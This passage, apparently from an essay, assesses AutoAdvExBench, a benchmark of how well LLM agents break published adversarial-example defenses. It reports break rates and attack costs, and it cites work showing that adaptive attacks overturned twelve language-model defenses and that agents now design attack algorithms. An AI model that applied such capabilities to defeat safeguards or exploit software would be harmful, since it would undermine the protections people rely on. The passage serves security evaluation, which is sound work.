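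These results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent attacks than they might seem. People wrote the four-stage plan, which ends with ordinary iterated gradient steps, so an agent could succeed without writing a special loss or explaining why the defense seemed to work. The benchmark therefore partly measures how many published defenses a standard attack can break once someone gets their gradients working. The models could also have seen published breaks of some of the defenses in training, although putting the attack paper in the prompt didn't help much.

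Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At those prices, anyone proposing a defense could run several agents against it before publishing it.

The published version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) includes stronger models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the simplified ones, and the best ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. The simplified defenses have clean code, so the gap suggests that these models could use the standard techniques and struggled mainly to apply them to messy research code.

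Those models are old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have published newer scores. The benchmark's public log of attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's agents would probably do much better, since so many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" over earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. That is a different task, but it also requires an agent to understand unfamiliar code and keep testing until something works.

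Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive testing also overturned the reported robustness of twelve language-model defenses. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents now design attack algorithms themselves. For image classifiers, the clearest counterexample to the 2020 claim would be an agent that broke a published defense before any person had. Nobody seems to have reported such a case yet, but few people re-test these defenses, with or without agents.
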